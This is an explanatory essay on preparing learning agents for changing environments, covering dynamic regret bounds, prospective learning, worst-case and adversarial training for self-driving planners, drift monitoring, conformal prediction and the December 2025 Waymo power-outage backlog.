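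A small trial can give the opposite result to a full launch. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a worst case in which the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population makes them fail. A navigation app could come close to this if it recommends a side road that it forecasts will be clear. The forecast comes true when a hundred test drivers take the road, but fails when ten thousand customers take it and cause a jam.

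## Preparing an agent for changes that can be anticipated

Developers can anticipate some changes and prepare an agent for them instead of waiting for it to fail. Winter arrives every year, a fund usually agrees a new mandate before it takes effect, and a navigation company can expect drivers to react to its forecasts, even if a small trial doesn't show how. Developers can use four broad methods, each of which makes different assumptions about the change, so an agent that is well prepared for one change can still fail under another.

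### Writing the specification

Preparation starts with listing the expected changes and, for each one, how likely it is, how large it may be and who controls it. The entries below are invented.

| Expected change | Who controls it | How likely | How large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow on a robotaxi's route | Nobody | 20 to 50 days each winter | Tyre grip falls to between one-third and two-thirds of its dry value |
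| Other funds copy a trading strategy | Other traders, who react to its profits | Probable within two years | Profit per trade falls by up to 80% |
| An intruder keeps returning to machines it already holds | The intruder | No fixed probability | Any share of its moves, up to all of them |
| The owner lowers the limit on losses | The owner | Certain, from 1 January | From 20% to 10% of the fund |

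The second column determines how to use the other two. Weather records give a fair estimate of how often it will snow, but records of past attacks are a poor guide to an adversary, so it is better to list what the adversary can do and the resources each move takes. The copying depends partly on the agent's own trades, so the entry should describe how other funds respond to them. Regular retraining may not fix this, since the agent can end up chasing its own effects. The new limit on losses needs no forecast, and the developers can have a second policy ready for the day it takes effect.

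People are more likely to be right about a range than a single figure, so ranges are more useful. Developers should also set aside a few plausible changes to use only for testing, as with held-out attackers.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can guarantee | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting after the change | Total change is limited and does not respond to the agent | A limit on the total shortfall | Errors after each change |
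| Learning the pattern of change | Past data reveal the pattern, and it continues | Nearly the best possible predictions, eventually | A long enough history |
| Optimising for the worst case | The list of possible environments includes the real one | A minimum expected result | Lower results in ordinary conditions |
| Training on generated hostile cases | The generated cases resemble real ones | Usually nothing | Computing time, and sometimes worse driving |

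### Adapting after the change

An agent can keep learning in use and correct its policy once the world has moved. It will lose something while it catches up, and dynamic regret measures how much. It is the agent's total shortfall against the best policy for each moment. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define it over $T$ steps as

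$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \rho_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t, a_t)] \big)$$

Here $r_t(s_t, a_t)$ is the average reward for the agent's action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward possible if the environment stayed as it is at step $t$. This standard is demanding because even an agent that found the best single policy for the whole period could have a large dynamic regret.

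The shortfall depends on how much the environment changes, so the theory limits the change with a variation budget $B$. If $p_t$ gives the probabilities of the next situation, the budget is

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( \max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)| + \max_{s,a} \lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1 \Big)$$

One large change and many small ones can use the same budget. Newer work such as *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses both measures.

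Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a limit on what any such agent can achieve. Leaving constants aside, every learning method has a dynamic regret of at least

$$B^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

in some environment with that budget. A simplified version of the argument shows where the powers come from. Divide the $T$ steps into blocks of $N$. If two actions differ in average reward by $1/\sqrt{N}$, the agent can't reliably tell them apart within a block, because the noise in an average of $N$ rewards is about as large. It therefore loses about $1/\sqrt{N}$ per step, or $T/\sqrt{N}$ in total. At the start of each block the better action may change, which uses $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the budget. With $T/N$ blocks, $B = T/N^{3/2}$, and eliminating $N$ gives the formula.

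| Steps, $T$ | Budget, $B$ | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.1 |

If the budget stays at 10 while the agent runs for longer, its average shortfall can shrink towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, with $B = bT$, the bound becomes $b^{1/3}T$, which allows an average shortfall of about $b^{1/3}$ however long the agent runs. More experience may not reduce the shortfall in this case, because the world changes as fast as the agent learns.

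What an agent can do is forget at the right speed. Cheung and colleagues have it learn only from its most recent $W$ observations, while Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, clear its memory on a schedule. A short memory makes estimates noisy and a long one makes them stale. As a rough model, suppose that the environment drifts by $b$ per step, so that the error is

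$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{W}} + bW$$

With $b = 0.001$, a memory of 100 steps gives an error of about 0.2, close to the minimum.

Forgetting carries risks when actions have lasting effects. Cheung and colleagues show that an agent with a memory of $W$ steps can estimate that getting from one situation to another takes about $W$ steps when it really takes only a few. They correct this by making the agent more optimistic about what it could reach.

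If the drift is outside the specification, at 0.008 per step, the agent with a memory of 100 has an error of 0.9, whereas a memory of 25 would have given 0.4. Some methods tune themselves without knowing the budget, but their guarantees are often weaker. Zhou and colleagues propose one with a bound of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which is about three times the limit in the table for a budget of 10 and 10 million steps. Mao and colleagues cite a method that avoids most of this penalty by running many copies of the learner at once.

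The guarantees fail more seriously when the environment changes in response to the agent, because they assume that it varies independently of the agent's policy. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, no method can keep its regret from growing in proportion to $T$ against an adversary that adapts to the agent. Mao and colleagues do apply their method to an opponent that changes slowly. This might describe funds that gradually copy a strategy, but not an intruder who switches tactics the day after the defender learns to block the old ones.

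A limit on the total shortfall doesn't limit the loss at any one step. A trading agent with small positions can afford a week of losses after each change, but a car should adjust to ice before it fails to stop.

### Learning the pattern of change

Rush hour changes traffic twice every working day, so the variation budget, which measures the total change in the environment, grows in proportion to time. An agent with a clock can anticipate these changes and need not lose any performance to them. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the budget grows this way, every method fails in some environment, but that environment need not have a regular pattern. Their theorem does not support their broader suggestion that no method could succeed whenever the budget grows this way.

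Prospective learning aims to use such patterns. The Future Learning Collective proposed it in the 2022 paper *Prospective Learning*, which also conjectured that some sequences of change are too complicated to learn from any finite history. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues developed the mathematics in a 2024 paper, also called *Prospective Learning*. An ordinary learner takes past data and returns one predictor. A prospective learner returns a whole sequence of predictors $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, one for each moment, and tries to minimize the expected value of its long-run average loss after the present time $t$:

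$$\limsup_{\tau \to \infty} \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau} \ell\big(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s\big)$$

$X_s$ is the input at time $s$, $Y_s$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss. (The limit superior is a technical device for averages that never settle.)

A family of changing processes is strongly learnable if one learner can get as close as we like to the lowest possible expected loss, with probability as near to 1 as we like, once it has seen enough data from any process in the family. The main theorem gives conditions under which a learner can achieve this by choosing the sequence of predictors that would have done best on past data. The family must be finite, the available sequences must include ones that come close to the best possible, and past average losses must become a reliable guide to future ones. The result depends mostly on the last condition, which amounts to assuming that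 the pattern continues.

Developers can implement the method by adding the time as an input to an ordinary neural network. The standard example is a task whose labels switch on a schedule. The number to classify is between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. The right answer is its sign for 20 steps, the opposite sign for the next 20, and so on. Any predictor that ignores time averages 50% accuracy in the long run, however much data it has. An agent that keeps adapting makes a burst of errors after each switch. The network that received the time eventually made almost no errors. De Silva and colleagues found the same advantage with handwritten digits and small photographs, where the task changed every ten steps.

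The comparison puts the alternatives at some disadvantage. It stops each adaptive method at a given moment and tests its latest predictor on all later data, although such a method would normally keep learning. The result shows that a learner can predict a regular change without new data, but not how much this would help an agent that gets new labels every day.

An agent may also learn the pattern of change and still be unable to predict far ahead. In another of their examples, a label changes at each step with probability 0.9. The best forecast of the next label is wrong 10% of the time, but the best forecast of a label far in the future is no better than a coin toss. If each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the lowest possible weighted average error is 35.7%. A learner can achieve this minimum and still be of little use for long-range planning.

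*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments. When the network saw each observation only once, it needed about 2,500 observations to learn a ten-step schedule, instead of 250. The paper also tested agents that forage on a track of seven squares with two food patches. The patches take turns holding food for ten steps each, and the food dwindles during each turn. The best policy is to leave a patch before its food runs out, to arrive at the other as it fills. A standard reinforcement-learning agent did not learn this policy. An agent trained on the prospective objective did better but left a few steps too early, and one that also received the time as an input behaved almost perfectly. The task is tiny, but it shows that prospective learning can work for choosing actions as well as making predictions.

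The same paper includes a good test of what happens when changes fall outside the specification. The developer has to choose how to represent time, and that choice encodes a guess about the pattern of change. Bai and colleagues compared waves of different lengths with powers of time ($t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and so on). The waves did best on a repeating schedule, where the powers failed, and the powers did best on a steady trend. The agent needed a representation of time that suited the kind of change, not just the information that the world changes with time.

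A learned schedule can also fail. If the labels start to switch every 25 steps instead of every 20, an agent that keeps to the old schedule will be right exactly half the time over each 200 steps, which is no better than guessing. The timing of rush hour is unlikely to change overnight, but an intruder who notices that the defender expects attacks at weekends is quite likely to change when they attack.

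### Forecasting how well a policy will do

An agent can skip the question of how the world changes and look only at how the change affects its results. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, fit a curve to those estimates and choose the policy with the best forecast. In this invented example, the curve is a straight line:

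| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Average | Forecast for episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Policy 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 |

An agent that maximizes its past average picks policy 1, and one that maximizes the forecast picks policy 2. For four episodes, the straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the results with weights −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The oldest episode has a negative weight, so doing badly in it raises a policy's forecast, because a low early result makes the upward trend steeper.

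The forecast is also noisier than the average. If the four estimates have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of the forecast is six times that of the average. The estimates themselves can be very noisy, because the agent didn't really follow the candidate policy in the past. Chandak and colleagues reweight the recorded rewards by how much more likely the candidate was to take the recorded actions:

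$$\hat{J}_i(\pi) = \sum_{t} \left( \prod_{l=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(A_i^l \mid S_i^l)}{\beta_i(A_i^l \mid S_i^l)} \right) \gamma^t R_i^t$$

In episode $i$, the agent followed policy $\beta_i$, and $S$, $A$ and $R$ are the recorded situations, actions and rewards. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the candidate $\pi$ is twice as likely as $\beta_i$ to take each of ten actions in a row, the tenth reward is multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before discounting. A few episodes can then dominate the forecast by chance.

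The method did better than two adaptive ones on three simulated problems. Chandak and colleagues say it assumes that results change smoothly and that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. Either condition could fail for a trading agent. Policy 2 in the table might be earning more each month because a trend is building, and then lose everything on the day the trend reverses, with no sign of this in its four results. Or its profits might be about to shrink because other funds have begun to copy its trades, and trading more would speed up the decline.

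Related methods need different information. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the environment and then finds a good policy for the forecast. It assumes that the agent can observe, with some noise, a quantity that fully describes the change. Road temperature might come close to this for ice, but it is hard to think of a similar quantity for an intruder's intentions. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) uses past data to optimize a policy for a chosen future date, which would suit an owner who knows when the policy will be used.

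### Optimising for the worst case

Sometimes the developers can say what may happen but not when or how often. They can then collect the possible environments in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ and choose the policy with the best result in the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$$

$J(\pi, P)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $P$. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's expected total reward is at least the value of this expression, whatever the probabilities are.

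Suppose that a trading agent has two plans. Plan A gains 10 in a normal period and loses 30 in a crash. Plan B gains 6 and loses 5. If a crash has probability $p$, the expected results are

$$\text{A: } 10 - 40p \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 6 - 11p$$

Plan A has the higher expected value only if $p$ is below $4/29$, or about 14%. Even if the chance of a crash is one in a million, the worst-case rule leads to plan B because −5 is better than −30. At that probability, the owner gives up almost 4 in every period for protection that will probably never be needed.

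The rule is less extreme if the set contains probabilities instead of outcomes. Distributionally robust optimisation takes this approach and prepares for the worst plausible probabilities. If records show one crash in 20 independent periods, the estimate of $p$ is 5% and the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, plan A has an expected value of about zero and plan B about 3.3, so the rule still picks B. If the records show five crashes in 100 independent periods, the estimate is again 5%, but the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At 11.3%, plan A is worth about 5.5 and plan B about 4.8, so the rule picks A. More data make the set smaller and the agent less cautious, which seems reasonable.

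The method guarantees a minimum result only for crashes of the kind on the list. Plan B may lose just 5 in those crashes because it includes insurance against a fall, but if the next crash bankrupts the insurer, plan B might lose 40, more than plan A.

Nobody can list every way in which traffic might behave, so driving researchers let an adversary search for bad cases and limit how far it may depart from normal traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes such a system, ADV-0. It trains a driving agent and an adversary in turns. In theory, the best adversary changes the probability of each traffic pattern $y$ from its normal value $P_0(y)$ to one proportional to

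$$P_0(y)\, e^{-J(\pi, y)/\tau}$$

The formula makes patterns in which the agent does badly more likely, by an amount that depends on the temperature $\tau$. For plan A and a normal crash probability of 5%, it raises the probability of a crash to about 13% for $\tau = 40$, 28% for $\tau = 20$ and 74% for $\tau = 10$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, a crash becomes certain and the method becomes the plain worst-case rule.

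In ADV-0, training against an extremely aggressive attacker worked less well than training against a moderate one. The paper suggests that such an attacker overwhelms the driver early in training, before the driver has learned anything general. A very high temperature also did worse, because it made the traffic barely hostile.

ADV-0 also did well outside its specification. The tests covered agents trained with six learning algorithms, driving in traffic from generators they had not met in training. Agents trained with ADV-0 crashed in 22% to 27% of these scenes, depending on the generator, compared with 31% to 37% for agents trained only on recorded traffic. In ordinary recorded traffic, the rates were 16% and 21%, so the preparation did not seem to make ordinary driving worse. But agents that crash in one ordinary scene out of six still have a lot to learn from any extra practice, and a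 good driver might well do worse in ordinary traffic after the same training.

The paper also proves a lower bound on performance in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma V_{\max} \sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]}$$

$J_{\text{adv}}$ is the agent's result against the adversary, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a policy, and KL measures how far the hostile traffic departs from the model of normal traffic. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of the square root is about $140\,V_{\max}$. A small divergence of 0.01 therefore subtracts $14\,V_{\max}$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also assumes that real traffic is close to the model. The crash rates are much better evidence than the theorem.

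### Training on generated hostile cases

Developers can also generate hostile cases and add them to the training data, although this method offers no guarantee. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, published in October 2026, roughly halved the collision rates of two planners this way, using only 50 new scenes for each.

Both planners had detected the vehicle they hit in about 96% of their collisions, so the researchers retrained only the part that plans the car's path. Finding scenes in which a particular planner fails was difficult because the planner takes video as input, and each scene needs about 1.4 hours of graphics-processor time to render. They therefore attached a copy of the planning part to a small network that takes map positions as input, and searched for hostile movements using this faster version. For each attack, a separate calculation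 looked for a safe escape, starting one second after the attack began. The researchers discarded the 15% of scenes in which it found none and used the escapes from the rest as the correct answers in training. Searching took about 30 processor-hours per planner and rendering took another 70. Searching with the real planner would have taken roughly 4,300.

The table shows closed-loop collision rates after training on different kinds of scene, 50 in each case.

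| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own small errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Hostile, but aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The rates after training are averages of three runs. DiffusionDrive's 19.2% had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but every run beat the original planner. Collisions in ordinary recorded driving hardly changed.

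The row for scenes aimed at the other planner is a test outside the specification. DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points of improvement when it trained on SparseDrive's weaknesses, while SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points when it trained on DiffusionDrive's. The search found mostly cut-ins against DiffusionDrive and a wider mix against SparseDrive, including head-on approaches and sudden braking. The researchers conclude that safety-critical training data are specific to a planner. The evidence for this is convincing for DiffusionDrive but much less so for SparseDrive, and two planners are too few to show which is typical. Until there is more evidence, developers who replace a planner should assume that they need new scenes.

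Each scene contained one hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, so a car that has learned to escape from a cut-in may not have learned to avoid people on foot or on bikes. The closed-loop tests also used only one simulator.

In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (November 2026) retrained three driving models with different shares of hostile data to test how much is too much. They scored the models in closed loop on ten scenarios. The score, out of 1, combines the distance completed with the quality of the driving.

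| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

All three did best at 25% or 50%. The labels overstate the hostile share because only 549 of the 700 scenes in the hostile set had a hostile version, so about 78% of the scenes were hostile at "100%". With one training run per cell and ten scenarios, many of these differences could be noise, particularly for VAD and DiffusionDrive. UniAD's result is lower at 75% than at 100%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

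UniAD's other scores support the pattern. As the label went from 0% to 100%, its open-loop collision rate on hostile scenes fell from 19.3% to 16.9%, but in closed loop its collision-avoidance score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 and its comfort score from 0.81 to 0.51. The model may have learned to swerve or brake for threats that didn't exist. A developer who checked only the open-loop figure would have picked the version that drove worse. ADV-0's poor results at the lowest temperature also fit the pattern. In the October study, hostile scenes made up only about 14% of the training samples, though nobody has tested whether that is the best share.

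Xie and colleagues also tested their retrained models on hostile scenes from two other generators. All three models had lower open-loop collision rates at 100% than at 0% on both sets, but often only slightly. UniAD's rate fell from 12.7% to 11.3% on one set and from 21.33% to 21.25% on the other. The models had learned a little about hostile traffic in general.

Evidence from outside driving is less encouraging. Training KEEP further against the attacker that had multiplied its losses recovered only a small part of those losses, and Go programs trained against known attacks still lost to new ones. In network defence and Go, unlike on most roads, the next opponent can look for weaknesses that the training didn't cover.

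### Prudence or excessive caution

People disagree about how far to prepare for the worst. The argument for doing so is that choosing by expected value requires probabilities, and records of rare events are too short to estimate them well. An owner who has seen one crash in 20 periods can't tell whether plan A or plan B has the higher expected value. With an adversary, there may be no stable probability to estimate. If someone can trigger the crash and would profit from doing so when the agent follows plan A, choosing plan A makes a crash more likely.

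Averages can also hide ruin. Suppose that the gains and losses of the two plans are percentages and that the owner reinvests everything. Long-run growth then depends on the average logarithm of the return:

$$\text{A: } (1-p)\ln 1.10 + p \ln 0.70 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\ln 1.06 + p \ln 0.95$$

Plan A grows faster only if $p$ is below about 11%, instead of 14%. An owner who can't recover from a large loss should be more cautious than the simple average would imply. But the 11% threshold is still much less strict than the worst-case rule, which would reject plan A at any probability above zero.

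The argument against caution is that it lowers the expected return in every period. At a crash probability of 1%, plan A brings in 960 on average over 100 periods, while the more cautious plan B brings in 589. The result also depends heavily on what the uncertainty set includes. A driving agent whose set includes pedestrians leaping into the road will be too cautious to drive, but if the set leaves them out, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

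Much of the disagreement goes away once the specification states who, if anyone, controls each change. An agent can plan for snow from how often it falls, and treating snow as an enemy wastes money. Relying on past frequencies is risky against an intruder, who can change tactics to achieve its aims. The hard cases are rare, severe events that nobody controls, such as market crashes, because the records are too short to resolve the disagreement and the loss may be permanent. Reasonable owners will differ on these cases, partly because some can survive a loss that would ruin others.

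An owner can set a limit on the worst loss and maximize the expected result within it. If the money can be split between the two plans, an owner who accepts a loss of at most 10 in a crash can put a fifth of it into plan A. With a crash probability of 5%, this raises the expected result from 5.45, with nothing in plan A, to 5.96. An owner who accepts a loss of 15 can put two-fifths into plan A and expect 6.47. The limit holds only for the kinds of crash on the list. In any other kind of crash, the owner has to notice the change and switch the agent to a simpler fallback before the losses grow.

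## Monitoring a deployed agent and falling back safely

Once an agent is in use, someone has to notice when conditions change in ways that aren't on the developers' list of expected changes, decide whether to retrain the agent, and switch to a fallback. The fallback is the simpler behaviour or the human that takes over when the agent should not rely on its policy. It needs testing as much as the agent does. In December 2025, the fallback for Waymo's robotaxis helped to jam the streets of San Francisco.

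### What to watch

An owner can measure four things, which differ most in how soon the information arrives.

| What the owner measures | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the mix of traffic on a network | At once | New software, new weather, a broken sensor | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| How unfamiliar each case looks | At once | Kinds of case that were absent from training | Attacks that resemble familiar harmless cases |
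| The predictor's errors | When the true answers arrive | A change in how inputs relate to answers | Failures too rare to show up in the count |
| Outcomes, such as losses, crashes and complaints | After the harm | Almost any serious fault, including a wrong goal | Near misses that nobody reports |

A drift detector compares recent measurements with older ones and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. Suppose a malware detector usually misclassifies 5% of files and analysts label 1,000 files a week. They should find about 50 errors a week, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the owner might set the alarm to go off above 70. If the error rate jumps to 8%, the alarm will probably go off in the first week, but if it rises gradually to 6%, the chance of an alarm in any given week is less than one in ten.

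Late labels make this worse. If analysts take 30 days to confirm what a file does, a detector that starts to fail on 1 March has no confirmed errors to show it until 31 March. The delay is also uneven. Analysts check flagged files promptly, but they label missed malware only after someone notices the damage. Early error counts therefore contain many false alarms and few misses, so a detector can seem to flag too many files when it is actually missing more malware.

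### Turning away unfamiliar cases

Transcend, a system for malware detectors, judges each prediction without waiting for labels. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, explain why it works and present an improved version called Transcendent. When the detector has classified an app, the system calculates how different the app is from earlier apps of the predicted class. For a linear detector such as Drebin, this nonconformity score can simply be how close the app lies to the boundary between malicious and harmless. The app's credibility is then

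$$p = \frac{\text{earlier apps of that class with a score at least as high}}{\text{all earlier apps of that class}}$$

If the detector classifies an app as harmless but only 12 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps were at least as unusual, the prediction's credibility is 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, the system rejects the prediction and quarantines the app for an analyst. Each class has its own threshold. Developers can check whether a threshold would separate correct predictions from incorrect ones by comparing the credibility of past predictions in each group. If the two groups' credibility values overlap heavily, the developers need a different measure of how unusual an app is (nonconformity score).

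The share of rejected apps can be used to detect drift without labels. As long as new apps resemble the old ones, about 5% of them will have a credibility below 0.05 and be rejected. A company that receives 1,000 apps a day should therefore expect about 50 rejections, and 150 would be a clear sign of change. But Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 apps a day. At 150 rejections a day, the backlog would grow by 70 apps a day during the period when analysts' labels matter most.

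Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on five years of Android apps and report that it outperformed earlier rejection methods. They also say that the original Transcend needed too much computing to be practical and that its tests had biases, which the TESSERACT rules address.

Rejection works only on malware that looks unusual to the detector. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family that the detector's features cannot distinguish from harmless apps. The system would accept such an app because it would look like a typical harmless one and so have high credibility. An attacker who knows about the quarantine has a strong incentive to write malware of this kind.

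### When to retrain

Retraining too seldom lets errors grow, and retraining too often wastes labels and testing. As a rough model, let each retraining cost $K$, and let each day of age add $c$ to the daily cost of errors. If the owner retrains every $T$ days, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{cT}{2}$$

which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2K/c}$. With $K = \$20{,}000$ and $c = \$100$, the owner should retrain every 20 days.

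Developers can also slow the ageing. Angioni and colleagues built a version of Drebin that limits the weights of the features most responsible for its decay. It lost performance more slowly than the original, so it needs fewer updates. If such a design halved $c$, the best interval in the example would grow to 28 days.

The model assumes steady ageing. After an abrupt change, the owner should not wait for the next scheduled date to retrain, but there may be too few labelled cases from the new conditions, so the agent needs a fallback until there are enough. The owner should also find the cause before retraining. Retraining won't repair a broken sensor, and if an adversary planted the recent data, the agent will learn what the adversary wants it to learn. $K$ should include the cost of testing the new version, because an update can introduce a new fault, which is how Waymo's trouble with school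 buses began.

### Ranges that widen after each error

A trading agent learns the actual result soon after each forecast, so it can keep correcting its confidence. It might forecast a range that should contain the next day's result 90% of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, takes the errors of, say, 1,000 past forecasts, finds the size that 90% of them did not exceed, and extends the range that far on either side of the new forecast. This is valid if past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but a market crash breaks that condition.

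Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add one line to the method. After each outcome, they set

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate (not a trader's alpha), and $\alpha_t$ is the working miss rate that determines the next range. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. In their experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.005. With these values, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the ranges stop changing on average when one outcome in ten misses.

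The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over $T$ steps, $\alpha_t$ moves by $\gamma$ times the difference between $\alpha T$ and the number of misses. It can't move far, because the range becomes infinite once $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, and an infinite range never misses. Therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

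This bound holds however the data change, even if an adversary chooses them. But if the working miss rate starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. That is 72 percentage points after a year of 250 trading days, which is too loose to be much use, and still 3.6 percentage points after 20 years. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream.

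In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, and coverage stayed near 90% for all of them. They show four of the stocks in detail because a version with a fixed $\alpha_t$ clearly failed on those. One of the four was Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

### How a good average hides a run of misses

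Daily forecast ranges with 90% coverage miss one outcome in ten on average, but the misses can all occur in a row. In the worst case after a sudden change, every outcome falls outside the range until the range becomes infinite, and every later outcome falls inside it.

| Days since the change | Misses so far | Miss rate so far | Working miss rate $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.1 |
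| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.055 |
| 23 | 23 | 100% | −0.0035 |
| 100 | 23 | 23% | 0.035 |
| 230 | 23 | 10% | 0.1 |

After 230 days the miss rate is exactly on target, even though the agent was wrong on each of the first 23 days. An agent that trades with borrowed money could be bankrupt by then. Gibbs and Candès judge coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A window that included all 230 days would have 90% coverage if the remaining days were normal.

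With a larger step of $\gamma = 0.05$, the range becomes infinite after three misses in a row instead of 23. But a single ordinary miss then nearly halves the working miss rate, so the ranges fluctuate in calm markets too.

A better remedy is to count misses over a short period as well as a long one. An alarm that goes off at five misses in ten days would sound on day five of the example. If misses are independent and happen 10% of the time, the probability of five or more in ten days is only 0.16%, so false alarms should come less than once in two years. The owner can also monitor the width of the range, and has good reason to stop trading when it becomes infinite, because an infinite range doesn't help in choosing a trade.

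None of this controls which outcomes the agent misses, so an adversary who can cause one miss in ten will choose the days when the agent has the most at stake.

### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some answers enough to add to the congestion.

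Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Many stood at junctions with their hazard lights on, and tow-truck operators spent hours moving them. The mayor heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and asked the company to clear the roads. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

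An invented example shows how a fallback with plenty of spare capacity can fail within minutes. Suppose that remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 200. If the cars asked independently of one another, the hourly number would have a standard deviation of about 14, so 600 would look absurdly safe. Then the power fails, every car has the same reason to ask, and demand rises to 2,000. The backlog grows by

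$$2{,}000 - 600 = 1{,}400 \text{ requests an hour}$$

If that went on for an hour, a new request would wait $1{,}400/600$ hours, or about two hours and 20 minutes.

The backlog eventually levels off, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If 1,000 moving cars send 2,000 requests an hour, each car asks twice an hour. The staff can answer 600 requests an hour, so the backlog stops growing when $600/2 = 300$ cars are still moving and the other 700 are stopped in the road. Once the power is back, the staff need about an hour and a half to release the stopped cars.

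Waymo's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Several experts told reporters they suspected a loss of mobile service, which would have cut the cars off from the remote staff no matter how many there were. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment Smith first wrote before the company gave its account, adds two other possibilities: the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the company may have handled the queue badly. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive can waste the staff's time, because a car at the back can't move until the car at the front does.

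To reduce the number of confirmation requests, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if only one request in five remained, demand would be 400 an hour and no backlog would form. The drawback is that the cars make more decisions on their own in unusual conditions, which the confirmations were meant to avoid. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and was adjusting them to its current scale. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles, while a recall in December 2025, after the fleet had grown, covered 3,067.

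Power cuts are common in California, so the specification of expected changes should have included this one. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A useful drill for any fleet of agents is to make them all ask for help within the same ten minutes, once with communications working and once without.

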